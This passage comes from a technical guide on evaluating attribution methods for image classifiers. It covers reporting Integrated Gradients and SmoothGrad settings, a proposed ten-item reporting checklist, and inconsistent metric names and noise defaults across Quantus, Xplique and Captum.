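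9. Publish the settings, the code and the scores for each image. For the combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the main text by Kowsar and colleagues gives 50 steps and 25 noisy copies, while the supplement gives 25 steps and 5 copies. Their noise level for SmoothGrad, 0.15, is also ambiguous. It is 15% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 3% after the usual ImageNet conversion.

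This takes more computation than a single table of averages, but the same maps can be reused for every baseline, and μFidelity can use the same altered images for all methods. Someone with little computing time should probably keep the random map and the second baseline and use fewer subsets, since differences between images usually cause more of the error than the choice of subsets does.

### What a reporting checklist adds

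Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using attributions should report. The first three define the question the attribution answers: the model and output being explained, the definition of a feature and any changes to the map before display, and the reference input. The next four describe the method, including its sampling, its random seeds and the axioms it satisfies. The last three are a randomisation test, at least one metric of fidelity or stability (the longer description calls for one of each), and the known failures that could apply.

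The checklist includes items that the procedure above leaves out, including a statement of which axioms a method satisfies and a randomisation test, which can detect maps that barely depend on the network. The test's result can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients and Gradient-times-Input as passing, but in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues both seemed insensitive to the weights when the comparison used absolute values.

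Sarpong and Commey's checklist is mainly a guide to reporting an attribution and covers less about comparing methods. It does not require random maps, several replacement values or intervals over images. It includes the reference that the method uses, but the replacement value in the metric can be different. One of its examples reports an Insertion area of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients without stating what the image looked like before the pixels were restored, so nobody could reproduce that number from the example. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard, so there is still time to add such items.

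Someone investigating why two methods disagree can first check that both explain the same output with features of the same size, then compare their references, then measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more compute. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is worth reporting as one between the methods. The same order would work for a disagreement between two metrics.

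### Quantus, Xplique and their defaults

The Python package Quantus offers more than 30 metrics, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it for the checklist's metrics. Xplique computes attribution maps as well as μFidelity, Deletion and Insertion. Captum includes infidelity and max-sensitivity. Using any of them is safer than writing a metric from scratch, but two libraries can return different numbers for what appears to be the same metric.

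Inconsistent metric names can make comparisons misleading. Tomsett and colleagues use "faithfulness", the original name of μFidelity, for the single-pixel correlation. In Quantus, the single-pixel correlation is named Faithfulness Estimate, μFidelity is named Faithfulness Correlation, and Deletion is named Pixel Flipping.

The settings can also differ. Stassin and colleagues describe the Quantus version of μFidelity as using Pearson correlation and the fall in probability. Xplique's documentation does not specify the type of correlation, and its default grid is 9 × 9.

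Even Quantus has two similar options for replacing pixels with noise. "Random" draws values between 0 and 1, and "uniform" draws them between the lowest and highest value in the image or patch. After the usual ImageNet normalization, "random" gives only pale, low-contrast noise, while "uniform" can span nearly the full brightness range of the photograph. If a paper reports only "a random baseline, computed with Quantus", readers can't tell which option it used.
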